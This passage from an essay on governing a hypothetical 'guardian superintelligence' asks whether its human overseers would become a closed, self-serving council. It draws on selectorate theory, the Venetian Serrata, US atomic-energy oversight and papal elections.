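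The critics did not need to know more physics than the commission to see that one agency was both promoting and policing the same industry. This counts against the strongest form of the premise. But the circle had lasted about thirty years by then, and it ended because the rest of Congress could vote to abolish it. The critics also concentrated on civilian reactors, which were in public view, and a protest group had no way to count the warheads, which even Symington had been unable to do.

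### Who can evaluate frontier AI

AI is already hard for outsiders to supervise in a similar way. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, writes that AI governance has the two problems that make expert agencies hard to supervise, because the supervisors know less than those they supervise and the two may want different things. He adds that it lacks the tools to build the kind of oversight that administrative law provides for agencies. Expert attention is scarce even inside AI companies. Caputo writes that they must ration red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

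Counting qualified evaluators would only partly test the premise, because the count would depend on how "qualified" is defined. An expert on pathogens may be able to tell whether a model gives dangerous advice without knowing how to train a model. A programmer who has tested only released models may know little about how a company handles unreleased ones. A strict definition would produce a small pool, mostly of people trained by the laboratories.

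The count would also have to include where evaluators had worked and where they hoped to work next. Someone who moves from a laboratory to a government can bring knowledge the government could not get otherwise, but may be reluctant to offend a former or future employer. Some people in nuclear policy had similar careers. Sterling Cole, for example, chaired the Joint Committee in 1953 and 1954 and later resigned from Congress to head the International Atomic Energy Agency. One such career is not evidence of bias, but if nearly everyone able to judge a technology had followed a similar path, the public would have few independent judges.

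A guardian superintelligence could make technical expertise a greater barrier to outsiders. Today an evaluator can gain experience with models from several competing companies. If the guardian prevented anyone from building a comparable system, only people to whom the council gave access could gain experience with one.

### Rival experts and administrative law

One reply is that experts rarely all agree, and outsiders can use their disagreements. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy almost always got its way when it was united, but when its members were divided, a determined chair of the Atomic Energy Commission could defy it. In 1973 a new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the commission's staff without the committee's consent, and some committee members admired her for it.

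Legislators can also build in disagreement by dividing authority so that no agency controls a whole field, as McCubbins suggests. In his example of workplace safety, one US agency originally had to identify a hazard before a second could regulate it. A separate institute might likewise have to confirm that a danger existed before a council could order the guardian to act on it. But the institute would need its own access to the evidence and staff who did not expect to join the council. Congress had in effect already funded rival experts in the Joint Committee's staff, but they came to seem closely allied with the Navy's supporters of nuclear submarines.

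Caputo replies that administrative law already governs agencies that know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Courts can then check whether the agency considered the whole record of evidence and gave reasons for its decision, even if they cannot tell whether the decision was correct. Those reasons must be the ones the agency acted on, not justifications devised afterwards. Agencies must also hear from the people affected, who often know things that the experts do not.

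Caputo writes about delegating decisions to AI systems, but the agencies he draws on are made up of people, so the same rules could apply to human overseers. A judge who knew nothing about machine learning could still ask whether the council had heard from a laboratory before closing it and had recorded the evidence against the laboratory. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and describes administrative law as imperfect, often vague and in upheaval. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer, having decided that deference gave agencies too much autonomy.

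This kind of review would fail if the council controlled the record. A judge can check whether a decision follows from the evidence in the file, but not whether the file is complete, unless someone independent can look at what the council left out. The need for secrecy would make that harder, since a public notice about a newly discovered way to make a pathogen could help someone make it. The guardian might also have to act within hours, before anyone could comment.

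Procedure can also favour the people it is meant to restrain. McCubbins describes how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission originally had to contract with outsiders to write its safety rules. The commission could not afford the full cost, so only groups willing to pay for the work took part, and these had the most at stake. If challenging a guardian's overseers required years of expensive technical argument, the companies that supplied the council might be the only ones able to do it.

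Courts also need someone to carry out their judgments. Congress could abolish the Atomic Energy Commission because the commissioners had no means of refusing. If a guardian took instructions only from its council, a court that ruled against the council would have to rely on the council to obey.

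## Selectorate theory and whom a small ruling group must please

The second premise is that the overseers need to please only a few people to keep their positions. If so, they could neglect nearly everyone else without risking their seats. Selectorate theory is an attempt to model mathematically how rulers' behavior changes with the number of people they depend on.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by two numbers, the size of its selectorate (S) and the size of its winning coalition (W). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, or a chance of joining the leader's supporters. The winning coalition is the smallest set of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and W depends on the voting rules.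 In a one-party state the selectorate may be the party's members, while the winning coalition is a handful of powerful officials.

The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office, but not that they are greedy. A leader with admirable aims also has to hold office to achieve them. She can spend whatever she doesn't need for her supporters as she likes, whether on a palace or a favourite cause.

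### Private and public rewards

Leaders reward their supporters with a mixture of public and private goods. Public goods, such as the rule of law or national security, benefit everyone in the society. Private goods, such as a monopoly or an opportunity to take bribes, go only to the people the leader picks. Most policies contain some of each. A defence contract can help protect the whole country, but if the leader gives it to a friend without competition, it also enriches the friend.

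Suppose a leader can either spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to every person in the country or divide the money among the supporters she needs. If she needs ten, each would get $100 and prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, each would get only $10 and prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when she needs fifty. So a leader who needs few supporters can hold on to power with private rewards, but as that number grows, she has to provide things that everyone can enjoy.

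If the chair of an oversight body divided a budget of 100 units equally among seven supporters, each would get about 14.3. Divided among five million voters, the same budget would come to 0.00002 each, too little to make any of them change sides.

For overseers, private goods might include early access to a new medical treatment, a research contract for a former laboratory or an exemption from surveillance. The guardian's main service, though, is largely a public good. Overseers can catch a pandemic disease like anyone else, so even a chair who needed only seven supporters would have reason to keep pathogens contained. The theory gives more reason to worry about benefits the council could withhold, such as a cure the guardian had discovered or the freedom to do research in a field the guardian policed.

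### What a challenger can promise

In the model, a challenger replaces the leader only if he leaves her with fewer than W loyal supporters and attracts at least W of his own. His best offer is to spend the whole budget on a new coalition that includes at least one of hers. But he can make that offer for only one round, because once in office he will learn whom he likes and trusts and rebuild his coalition around them. Someone who deserts the leader to join him can't know in advance whether he will keep them. Their chance of a lasting place is W/S, the ratio that sets the loyalty norm.

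If personal liking plays only a negligible part, the leader survives when

v(m) ≥ (1 − δ) v(R) + δ [ (W/S) v(m) + (1 − W/S) u(m) ].

R is the whole budget, and m is the part the leader spends each round. That spending is worth v(m) to a supporter and u(m) to someone outside the coalition, who gets only the public goods. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward in the next round is worth relative to the same reward now. The left side is what a supporter gets each round by staying. The right side is a weighted average of the challenger's one generous payment and what a deserter can expect after that.

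Because u(m) is smaller than v(m), a lower W/S makes desertion less attractive, so the leader can spend less and still survive. A small W strengthens this effect, because most rewards are then private and a supporter who loses a place loses nearly everything. Leaders therefore do best with few essential supporters and a huge pool of possible replacements. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare this arrangement to universal suffrage with rigged elections. The Soviet leadership had a similar advantage because it could fill posts from a very large party.

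### Whom the chair must please inside the council

Suppose the council of twelve has a chair who controls the 100 units each year, and replacing the chair takes seven votes. If only the twelve sitting members count, W/S is 7/12, so a member who deserts the chair has a 58 per cent chance of a place in the next chair's coalition. If the chair can dismiss members and replace them from a pool of 10,000 qualified people, W/S is 7/10,000, and the chance is 0.07 per cent.

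The figure for the sitting members needs correcting, because the deserter's chance is 6 in 12. When W is more than half of S + 1, as seven of twelve is, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a different version of the model, in which the leader only has to stop the challenger from reaching W rather than keep W supporters herself. Six loyal members out of twelve can do that, and six would be enough for the next chair too.

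Suppose that all rewards are private, that members value every unit equally, and that a reward next year counts for nine-tenths of the same reward now. A chair who can draw on a pool of 10,000 candidates then has to spend about 10 units a year to keep seven supporters, or 1.4 each. A chair limited to the sitting members has to spend about 15.6 to keep six, or 2.6 each. The pool therefore cuts the reward needed per supporter by almost half. A much smaller pool has nearly the same effect: with 100 candidates, the chair would spend about 10.7.

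A leader can also spend less on patient supporters, because they care more about future rewards, which only the current leader can guarantee. If next year's reward is worth 99% as much to supporters as this year's, the chair with the pool spends about 1 unit a year and the chair without it about 1.7. Overseers who expected to serve for decades might well be patient.

These figures assume that the chair can dismiss members. The council described earlier fills its vacancies by majority vote, so if its members serve for life, the chair cannot threaten to replace them with any of the other 9,988 candidates. Life tenure would protect members from the chair, but it would also protect them from everyone else.

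A rule meant to prevent hasty changes could help a chair hold on to power. If founders required nine of the twelve votes to remove a chair, the chair would need only four loyal members to stay in office, and could spend even less in total to keep them.

The model fits a council of equals less well. If nobody controls the budget or the agenda, there is no leader to please, and a majority of seven could share the benefits among themselves. The written rule may also overstate how many seats it takes to control a council. In 80,000 Hours' fictional Oversight Council, three of nine were enough.

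### Whom the council must please outside

A chair who depends on six or seven colleagues has some reason to treat them well, but that does little for the public. In the example above, taking away the pool raised the chair's yearly spending from 10 units to 15.6, but all of it went to council members. Whether the council serves anyone else depends mainly on which outsiders can remove its members.

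If the council fills its own vacancies and nobody outside can dismiss an overseer, the overseers formally have to please nobody. If twelve governments each appoint one overseer and can recall that person at will, each overseer has to please whoever makes that decision in one government. That may be only twelve people in all, though some of them have to please millions of voters. If the whole world elected the council, the overseers would need too many votes to win them with private rewards, so they would have to compete by offering public goods.

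A ruling group may also have to please people who have no formal vote, because they can sometimes make a decision unworkable. OpenAI's directors, for example, used their authority to dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023 but took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. A council overseeing a guardian superintelligence might have fewer such people to please if the guardian did the work of its staff.

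Selectorate theory is about leaders who face some risk of losing office, so it does not cover a council that nobody can remove. Such overseers could be as generous or selfish as they pleased. The theory implies only that they would have no electoral reason to be generous. The public would therefore depend on their character and on whatever limits the guardian enforced.

### The dispute over the evidence

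All this assumes that coalition size changes how rulers behave. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the same four political scientists tested that claim with regressions, which estimate how one quantity varies with another when other factors stay the same. They reported that governments with larger winning coalitions did better on many measures, including economic growth, civil liberties, literacy and public health. Their data were rough because they derived W and S from existing ratings of political institutions, which gave W only five possible values and S only three.

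Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious error in the method of *The Logic of Political Survival*. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so a regression has to separate the effect of coalition size (W) from the other effects of democracy. The usual way is to include a measure of democracy alongside W. The book's regressions included only the part of that measure that W and selectorate size (S) could not predict, so any effect that coalition size shared with democracy was counted as an effect of coalition size alone. Clarke and Stone proved that this distorts the estimate for W exactly as leaving democracy out would, an error known as omitted-variable bias.

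Clarke and Stone then put democracy back in and reran the regressions. Of the 70 estimated effects, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 changed sign while remaining significant. The original method had exaggerated 64 of the 70. The book had estimated that life expectancy was nearly 13.5 years higher under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, a gap Clarke and Stone judged to be more than four times too large. Larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending instead of higher. Clarke and Stone allowed that the theory might still be correct and the data at fault. But when they tried another measure of W/S, 10 results contradicted the theory, 17 were insignificant and 2 supported it.

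The four replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008). They accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion drawn from it. In new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy in the ordinary way, coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements did.

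In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a better measure of coalition size using data from V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' political institutions in detail. They compared it with eight widely used indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy, and it generally explained policy better, both among democracies and among other regimes. The result for non-democracies is especially relevant here because a self-appointing council would be more like them than like a democracy. A better fit does not prove that coalition size causes the differences in policy, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also helped devise the theory.

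Both sides of this dispute give reason to worry about the overseers. If W drives good government, a council with a tiny W is likely to govern badly. If democracy works through other features, such as a free press and legal opposition parties, a self-appointing council would probably lack those too. The dispute matters more for choosing remedies. Founders who believed the theory might simply increase the number of people who can remove an overseer, but if Clarke and Stone are right, that could achieve little on its own.

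In laboratory experiments, the experimenter sets the rules, which avoids the problem of separating coalition size from democracy. Bausch (2014), in *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory*, found that leaders invested more in public goods under democratic rules than under autocratic rules. Citizens were better off on average under democratic rules, while leaders earned more under autocratic rules.

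In a later experiment, reported in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2015), leaders played a game against other groups, distributed the winnings within their own group and then stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to give private goods to particular people. The supporters of small-coalition leaders also received more private goods in later rounds than non-supporters did, and the leaders' own earnings rose over time. The players had only short-term experimental payoffs at stake and could treat the experiment as a game to win. People who had accepted responsibility for everyone's survival might behave differently. But the experiments support the claim that the selection rule itself affects leaders' choices.

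### Time in office

Overseers might serve much longer than most heads of government, and selectorate theorists have studied how leaders fare as their time in office grows. Autocrats last about twice as long as democratic leaders on average, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and autocrats who survive the first few years often leave office only through old age or illness.

In the original selectorate model, a new leader learns at once whom to trust. In *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023), she learns gradually and removes supporters she finds she doesn't trust, so those who remain become less likely to be removed. Suppose she would trust half of her initial supporters if she knew them well, and each year she has a 20 per cent chance of discovering that she doesn't trust any given one of the rest. A supporter's chance of removal within the year is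 then 10 per cent at the start, about 5 per cent for those who remain after five years, and about 2 per cent for those who remain after ten.

Supporters who feel safer value their places more, so they become more loyal, and the leader can keep them with fewer rewards. She also has less need to placate the public, because potential rebels can see that her coalition will defend her. Both changes lead her to provide fewer public goods and to make private goods a larger share of what she provides. As argued earlier, fear of exclusion by the next leader also keeps supporters loyal. They are therefore most loyal when they feel safe under the present leader and expect to be at risk under anyone else.

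Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. Between a leader's first and tenth years, the provision of public goods fell only slightly, by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much countries typically differ. Freedom of assembly fell more, by about 17 per cent of a standard deviation. Moving from a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one raised the provision of public goods by about 40 per cent of a standard deviation.

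In comparisons of the same leader at different times, the declines in freedom of assembly and the rise in torture remained significant, but the other policy results did not. Part of the apparent decline could therefore come from differences between leaders who last and leaders who don't. The average tenure in the data is only about four years, so changes within one leader's tenure are hard to detect, and the data are a poor guide to someone who might oversee a guardian for forty years.

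### Why a few insiders may check a ruler better

Selectorate theory suggests that rulers behave better when they need the support of more people. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues, however, that a dictator is safer sharing power with many groups than with a few who trust one another. A single insider is usually too weak to punish a dictator, so insiders have to act together, which is harder for a large group with conflicting interests. Each faction fears that its allies will betray it after the dictator falls, and the dictator can buy off the weaker ones.

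Kaire scored 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017 on power-sharing and on cohesion, meaning how few distinct interests the regime contains. Kaire's formula adds power-sharing to the product of power-sharing and cohesion, so a regime whose insiders hold no power scores zero, however cohesive they are. North Korea's ruling party, for example, is cohesive, but its members can do little because the leader shares little power with them.

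Mexico is Kaire's main illustration. The Institutional Revolutionary Party, which ruled until 2000, constrained its presidents for decades and made them respect term limits. Reforms in 1977 and 1983 let in genuine opposition parties and gave local authorities more power, and presidents then found it easier to sideline the old party leaders. President Miguel de la Madrid recalled that the old guard "understood that they were not indispensable". His remark fits selectorate theory as well, because he had more potential supporters to choose from and his existing ones were easier to replace.

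Kaire's evidence against large coalitions is weaker than it first appears. He argues that small groups coordinate better and builds this into his measure of insiders' cohesion, which counts divided military commands, second legislative chambers and strong outside interest groups as signs of low cohesion. He doesn't test the effect of group size directly. His measure is still useful, since it predicted human rights in autocracies from 1949 to 2008 better than two existing measures of how much power dictators share. Countries whose insiders scored higher had better human rights records.

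Kaire's argument implies that twelve overseers would be well placed to restrain their chair if each had real power. If they shared a background, they might trust one another enough to act. Founders who appointed overseers from rival governments to make the body more representative might give the chair factions to play off against each other.

However, restraining a council's chair does not necessarily restrain the council. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe gave party officials and the military more power in return for helping him repress the opposition, and they became strong enough to remove him as his health failed, after almost forty years. In Mexico, party leaders became less united, which left presidents less constrained, but according to Kaire it also left the regime too weak to resist public demands for democracy in 2000.

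Both theories give overseers a reason to restrict who can join their council. In Kaire's theory, newcomers with different interests would make it harder for overseers to act together against the chair. In selectorate theory, a chair who can draw on 10,000 candidates can keep supporters with small rewards, so those supporters would gain from a rule that made most of the candidates ineligible. They could honestly defend this rule as protection against a domineering chair, even though it would also make their own seats scarcer and more valuable.

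## How a council closes its membership, with Venice after 1297 as the case

Between 1297 and 1323, the members of Venice's Great Council passed a series of laws that turned an annual appointment into a hereditary right, making most of their potential rivals ineligible. Historians call this change the Serrata, or closure. It is a good test of the third premise, that those who control entry to a ruling body narrow it, because the laws and many of the earlier membership lists survive.

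### An open council with great families in it

Thirteenth-century Venice was a republic of merchants. Its head of state, the doge, could do little without his councils, and the Great Council, founded in 1172, had come to elect him through a mixture of lots and votes. The city depended on trade with the eastern Mediterranean, and a contract called the colleganza let poor men take part. An investor supplied the money and usually took three-quarters of the profit, while the merchant who made the voyage kept the rest. Zaccaria Stagnario, whose grandfather had been a slave, sailed to Constantinople on such a contract in 1199. By 1207 he held public office there and was investing in other men's voyages.

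Nobody had a right to a seat on the Great Council. *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance* (Knapton, Law and Smith, 2014) contains the laws on membership, which the historian Benjamin Kohl collected and translated. Under these laws, in the 1280s, four nominators, picked partly by lot, chose a hundred ordinary members each autumn and had to finish before they left the doge's palace. Other men sat because of their office.

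Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, sorted by family the 8,178 legible names on the surviving lists, which cover about twenty sessions between 1261 and 1296. The council averaged 415 members, and the figure counts each member once for every session he sat in. In the first three sessions 162 families had seats, and 21 of them held half. By the last three sessions 47 of the 162 had lost every seat, and 50 new families held 13 per cent of the seats. The Caroso family had gone from no seats to 28th place, while the Falier family, which had provided two doges, had dropped from sixth to seventeenth. Most of the new families appear in contracts for long-distance trade.

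### Twenty-six years of small changes

In October 1286, eleven years before the closure, the heads of the Council of Forty, a smaller body, proposed that nobody should join any council unless he or a male-line ancestor had already sat on one. The doge proposed keeping the existing custom and won by 82 votes to 48, with ten abstentions.

The law of 28 February 1297 was milder, and it passed. The Forty would vote separately on each man who had sat in the previous four years, and he would keep his seat if he got 12 votes. If all forty voted, it took 29 of them to remove him. Men who had not sat in those years also needed 12 votes, but three nominators had to propose them first, and the nominators acted only when the doge and his councillors asked them to. In September 1298 the council made the arrangement permanent. Later laws made it steadily harder for newcomers to get in.

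| Year | What a newcomer needed |
|---|---|
| 1297 | Nomination, then 12 votes in the Forty |
| 1300 | Prior approval by a majority of the Forty, with at least 20 present |
| 1307 | Prior approval by five of the doge's six councillors and 25 of the Forty |
| 1310 | Five councillors, 30 of the Forty and a majority of the Great Council |
| 1315 | Five councillors, 30 of the Forty and two-thirds of the Great Council |
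| 1319 | Proof that a paternal ancestor had sat |
| 1323 | A father and a grandfather who had both sat |

The council also closed indirect routes to membership. From 1308, a man who was otherwise ineligible could no longer enter by holding an office that came with a seat. From 1317, anyone who enrolled as a candidate without the right to do so faced a fine of 300 lire, more than 90 gold ducats, and two years later the state's prosecutors had to check every name.

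None of the laws passed before 1319 looked as drastic as the rejected bill of 1286. A member who opposed the law of 1307, for example, would have been arguing over a few extra votes in a committee. Yet the rule of 1310 was already stricter than the 1286 bill, which would have admitted an outsider approved by most of the doge's councillors and most of the Great Council. *Justifying the Serrata* (Orlando, 2021) studies how the ruling class justified the reform and disguised how much was changing.

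### Why the incumbents shut the door

Puga and Trefler argue that newly rich families threatened the established ones. A council seat gave access to well-paid offices, especially in the colonies Venice had seized after the conquest of Constantinople in 1204, and each newcomer reduced everyone else's share. That explains why incumbents wanted to close the council, but not why the closure began in 1297, since they would have had the same motive in 1250.

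To explain the timing, Puga and Trefler built a model in which the people shut out can revolt. Let P<sub>H</sub> be the share of the population that is rich and sits on the council, and P<sub>M</sub> the share of middling wealth that hopes to join. A revolt against closure succeeds when

β P<sub>H</sub> < P<sub>M</sub>

β is greater than 1 and measures how much more effective a member is in a fight than a non-member, since members control the state's forces. Suppose β is 3 and the middle group is 40 per cent of the population. If members are 10 per cent, they lose. Once trade has made 15 per cent of the population rich enough to sit on the council, they win and can safely close it. On this account, the trade that opened the council eventually made its members strong enough to close it.

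In 1300 a commoner named Boccono forced his way into the council chamber with eleven associates, and the authorities hanged their bodies in St Mark's Square. An armed rising in June 1310 failed partly because a storm separated its two columns. Within a month the government set up the Council of Ten, which grew into a secret police. These revolts fit the model if the Serrata provoked them, but some historians attribute them to personal grievances or clan rivalry.

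The evidence that great families were losing ground is also weaker than it looks. Puga and Trefler ranked families by their seats at the start, so the leaders were likely to slip somewhat whatever happened, and the original 162 could only lose seats to newcomers. The best evidence that the laws worked is that families disappeared from the council at a rate of 1.2 per cent a year before the Serrata and about 0.14 per cent a year between 1323 and 1500, despite the plague. We cannot tell from the lists why anyone voted as he did.

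### A council that grew as it closed

The title of the historian Frederic Lane's 1971 essay on the reform, *The Enlargement of the Great Council of Venice*, challenges the word "closure" (*Serrata*). The council grew from an average of 415 members to about 950 by 1323, an estimate based on votes cast. Of the 257 families in the council that year, 107 had held no seats in 1293–96, and 76 of those do not appear on any surviving list from 1261 onwards. More new families entered during the Serrata than during the three open decades before it. A University of Padua lecture attributes the 1297 reform to the war with Genoa, when Venice needed more people to take part in government. Kohl's edition describes that year's law as "in the longer term a closing out, initially also a closing in".

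Puga and Trefler argue that the incumbents admitted the people most able to overthrow them. In their model, the council next barred outsiders from the most profitable trade. This hurt everyone outside the council, a much larger group than those who had hoped for a seat. To survive the reaction, members had to make up at least 1/(1 + β) of the population, which is a quarter if β is 3. A council with 15 per cent of the population would have to admit another 10 per cent first. Once inside, the new members had the same reason as the old ones to keep everybody else out.

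This could be true even if many who voted for the law of 1297 sincerely meant to broaden the council. Lane's point does show that counting members is a poor way to detect closure. Closure depends on whether outsiders can still get in, and after 1323 hardly any could. The main exception came in 1381, when the council admitted families who had helped to win the war against Genoa.

### Who gained

In 1324 the new nobility passed a law forbidding merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which shut poorer men out of large-scale trade. Puga and Trefler found 381 surviving colleganza contracts. Commoners, meaning men with no relative on the council from 1261 to 1323, took part in 51 per cent of the contracts from 1241–61, 27 per cent of those from 1310–23 and one of the 34 later ones. But all 34 came from a single notary, and commoners had appeared in 7 of his 44 contracts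 from the seven years before the law. The fairer comparison is within his contracts, where the share fell from 16 per cent to 3 per cent, and these numbers are small.

The state also took over the galleys, the fast armed ships that carried silk, spices and bullion, and auctioned each voyage to a private operator. Only nobles could bid. At first many did, and in the recovery after 1380 two-thirds of noble families took part. But a galley's cargo was often worth more than 150,000 ducats, so bidders raised money from their brothers and then from their in-laws. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 families owned 38 per cent of all the shares.

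Puga and Trefler digitized the records of 6,959 marriages between noble families from 1400 to 1599. They scored each family by how often it married into other high-scoring families. The 12 families that held half of all the galley shares in 1495–1529 were all in the top tenth by this score in the 1400s. Every family in that top tenth had been in the top quarter by council seats before the Serrata. None of the families that first gained seats during the Serrata became important in the marriage network.

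The marriages show that power lasted, but they do not prove that closure preserved it, because there is no similar record from before 1297. An early advantage was also not enough to keep a family powerful. The Tron and Venier families had held many seats in the thirteenth century, but they married less well and became fierce critics of the galley operators.

Many of the less successful nobles became poor but kept their votes. In 1367, on their fifth attempt, they overcame opposition from the richest families and won a law requiring the Great Council to approve every candidate for a government job. Between 1380 and 1420 further laws reserved particular jobs for poor nobles. This gave them a reason to define nobility more strictly, because rich patrons had been giving jobs to illegitimate sons and other relatives outside the nobility. The poor nobles did much to tighten the definition, and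 a law of 1422 even excluded sons whose mothers were of "low or vile condition".

### Five centuries as a custodian

When a hereditary body admits no new families, the number of families in it can only fall. Of the 165 families with seats in 1293–96, 36 were gone by 1500. Venice made exceptions in emergencies, and in the seventeenth century it sold noble status to rich families when a war with the Ottomans over Crete was draining the treasury. The nobility still kept shrinking. In May 1797, with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon, the Great Council voted to end the republic, five hundred years after the first law of the Serrata.

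The Venetian government's long survival suggests that a closed body can manage some things competently. According to COVE's *The Serrata of the Great Council*, an online teaching resource, Padua and Ferrara turned to rule by one man to settle similar unrest in the same period. Venice kept its doges under control, and its internal violence subsided after it stopped Doge Falier's attempt to overthrow the council in 1355. By the mid-1500s it was one of Europe's leading producers of woollen cloth. Some of this success may have come from the councils and laws Venice established before it closed its membership.

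The nobles were worse custodians where their private interests differed from the city's. In 1506 Michiel da Lezze instructed his son, who was operating a galley, to collude with the other operators to force down the price of wool in Valencia, and once home they colluded again to push up the price in Venice. The galleys were also warships that the state could requisition. Every noble wanted Venice to survive, but after 1500 the families that controlled the galleys increasingly frustrated requisitions that interfered with trade, because they did not want to lose a season's profits to the city's defence.

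By analogy, a closed council overseeing a guardian superintelligence might prevent pandemics for centuries and still judge poorly which laboratories should be allowed to operate.

### What an oversight body would share with Venice

The clearest similarity would be control over the rules of entry. Venice's council voted on its own membership laws, and an oversight body could do the same unless its founders gave that power to someone else. Its seats would also be valuable, probably more valuable than a Venetian noble's seat. Overseers with no other career to return to would have the most to lose from opening the seats to more people, like the poor nobles who wanted nobility defined strictly.

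New AI companies, governments with growing technical expertise and researchers whom the overseers' council had not trained might also become rivals and claim a place on it. In Venice, at least until 1324, a merchant could get rich without the Great Council's approval. But a guardian that blocked competing systems would keep many of these rivals from becoming strong enough to make a claim.

Overseers probably wouldn't leave their seats to their children, because the work would take skills that children do not inherit. They would be more likely to choose their own successors. That could look much more open than Venice, since they could always choose a stranger, but a ban on hereditary seats alone would not prevent it.

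A council of twelve could not double in size without becoming a different kind of body. It might instead offer its strongest critics advisory posts or research licences, which would give them a role but no vote.

The largest difference between Venice and a guardian's overseers is the threat of revolt. Venice's incumbents had to admit 107 families partly because those families could have fought them. In Puga and Trefler's model, the share of the population that has to be inside falls as β, the number of outsiders each insider can hold off, rises. For twelve people to hold out against eight billion, β would have to be about 670 million. No army has ever given its commanders that advantage, but an obedient guardian might give it to its overseers, who would then have no need to let anyone in.

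## Bodies that appoint their own successors, from cardinals to company boards

Even a council safe from outsiders would have to replace members lost to old age. The fourth premise, that overseers choose successors like themselves, assumes that sitting members control who comes next as well as having a preference. The papacy and company boards are useful tests of that control, because in both an incumbent helps pick the people who will later choose his successor or judge his work.

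### How a pope shapes the next election

Only the pope can create cardinals, and the cardinals elect the next pope, in practice from among themselves. Each pope therefore picks many of the people who will choose his successor.

Rules from three periods determine how much influence a pope gains over the choice of his successor by appointing cardinals. In 1059 Pope Nicholas II gave the leading role in papal elections to the cardinal bishops, the most senior cardinals, taking power from Roman noble families who had been installing their own popes. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council, a general assembly of bishops, required a two-thirds majority, after a disputed election had left the Church with rival popes for almost twenty years. In 1970 Paul VI took the vote away from cardinals who had turned 80.

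The two-thirds rule limits a pope's influence over the choice of his successor, since a bare majority of his own appointees can't elect anyone. The age limit tends to increase that influence, because it mostly removes electors named by earlier popes.

When Francis died in April 2025, 135 cardinals were young enough to vote, according to OPB's *Who are the cardinals selecting the next pope?* (2025). Two stayed away. Francis had named 108 of the 133 who took part, Benedict XVI had named 20 and John Paul II five, according to Channels TV. A candidate needed 89 votes, so Francis's appointees could have elected a pope on their own with 19 votes to spare. The other 25 electors would have needed 20 of those appointees to join them to block a candidate. Francis had also exceeded the 120-elector limit that John Paul II set in 1996, according to Catholic News Agency's *2025 conclave to be largest in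 Catholic Church's history* (2025). The limit did little to restrain him because he had the authority to change it.

On 8 May 2025, the cardinals elected Robert Prevost on the fourth ballot, and he took the name Leo XIV. He called all the cardinals to Rome in January and June 2026 to consult them, not to create new ones.

### Why choosing the electors does not settle the election

Popes name the cardinals who elect their successors, but those successors do not always continue their line. The 2005 election suggested continuity. John Paul II had named all but two of the 115 electors, and they chose Joseph Ratzinger, his chief official for doctrine for more than twenty years, who became Benedict XVI. But in 2013 another 115 electors, all appointed by John Paul II or Benedict, chose Francis, who later restored restrictions on the old Latin Mass that Benedict had lifted. In 1958 a college that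 Pius XII had mostly appointed elected John XXIII, who called the Second Vatican Council within months of taking office.

Part of the explanation is that a pope is dead or retired by the time his appointees vote, so he cannot punish them or offer the future rewards that, in selectorate theory, keep a leader's supporters loyal. Nor can anyone else easily do it for him, because officials burn the ballots and an elector who reveals how the voting went faces excommunication. On a council of overseers, most of the members who had picked a newcomer would still be there to see how the newcomer voted.

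The electors also cannot hold the new pope to any commitment, or correct their mistake if they misjudged him, because he has supreme authority and serves for life. A misjudged overseer would hold only one vote in twelve. For both reasons, a council that chose its own members would probably drift from its founders' views more slowly than the papacy has drifted from one pope's views to another's.

Cardinals whom the same pope appointed may also disagree with one another, because popes choose cardinals for many reasons besides their opinions. Francis passed over some traditional archdioceses in favour of distant places that had never had a cardinal, Brockhaus reported in *How Pope Francis shaped the College of Cardinals*. Many of the 2025 electors first met one another in the week before the conclave, according to the news report *Conclave voters urged to elect a pope who seeks unity*.

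Baratto, Casanovas and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between episcopal genealogy and ideology in the Roman Catholic Church*, tried to measure how strongly shared patronage correlates with shared opinions. For each of 245 living cardinals, they recorded the principal consecrator, the bishop who led the ceremony that made the cardinal a bishop. A language model scored the cardinals' recorded statements on ten topics from −2 (strongly conservative) to 2 (strongly progressive).

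Cardinals who shared a principal consecrator were about 1.8 points closer in their views on same-sex couples and about one point closer on remarried divorcees. John Paul II had consecrated 15 of the 31 cardinals in this part of the analysis. Twenty years after his death, these 15 were clearly more conservative on gender, family and sexuality than the other 16. But a shared consecrator made no significant difference to views on migration, where a shared home country mattered more, or on whether the pope should share more decisions with other clergy.

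The paper came out of a five-day workshop, and many cardinals had no recorded view on a given topic. Only 28 had one on priestly celibacy. The paper also can't show whether a bishop influenced the men he consecrated or they already agreed with him. Still, its mixed results fit the history. A patron's influence can last for decades on some questions without producing a college that agrees on everything, and an election may be decided by a question on which his influence didn't last.

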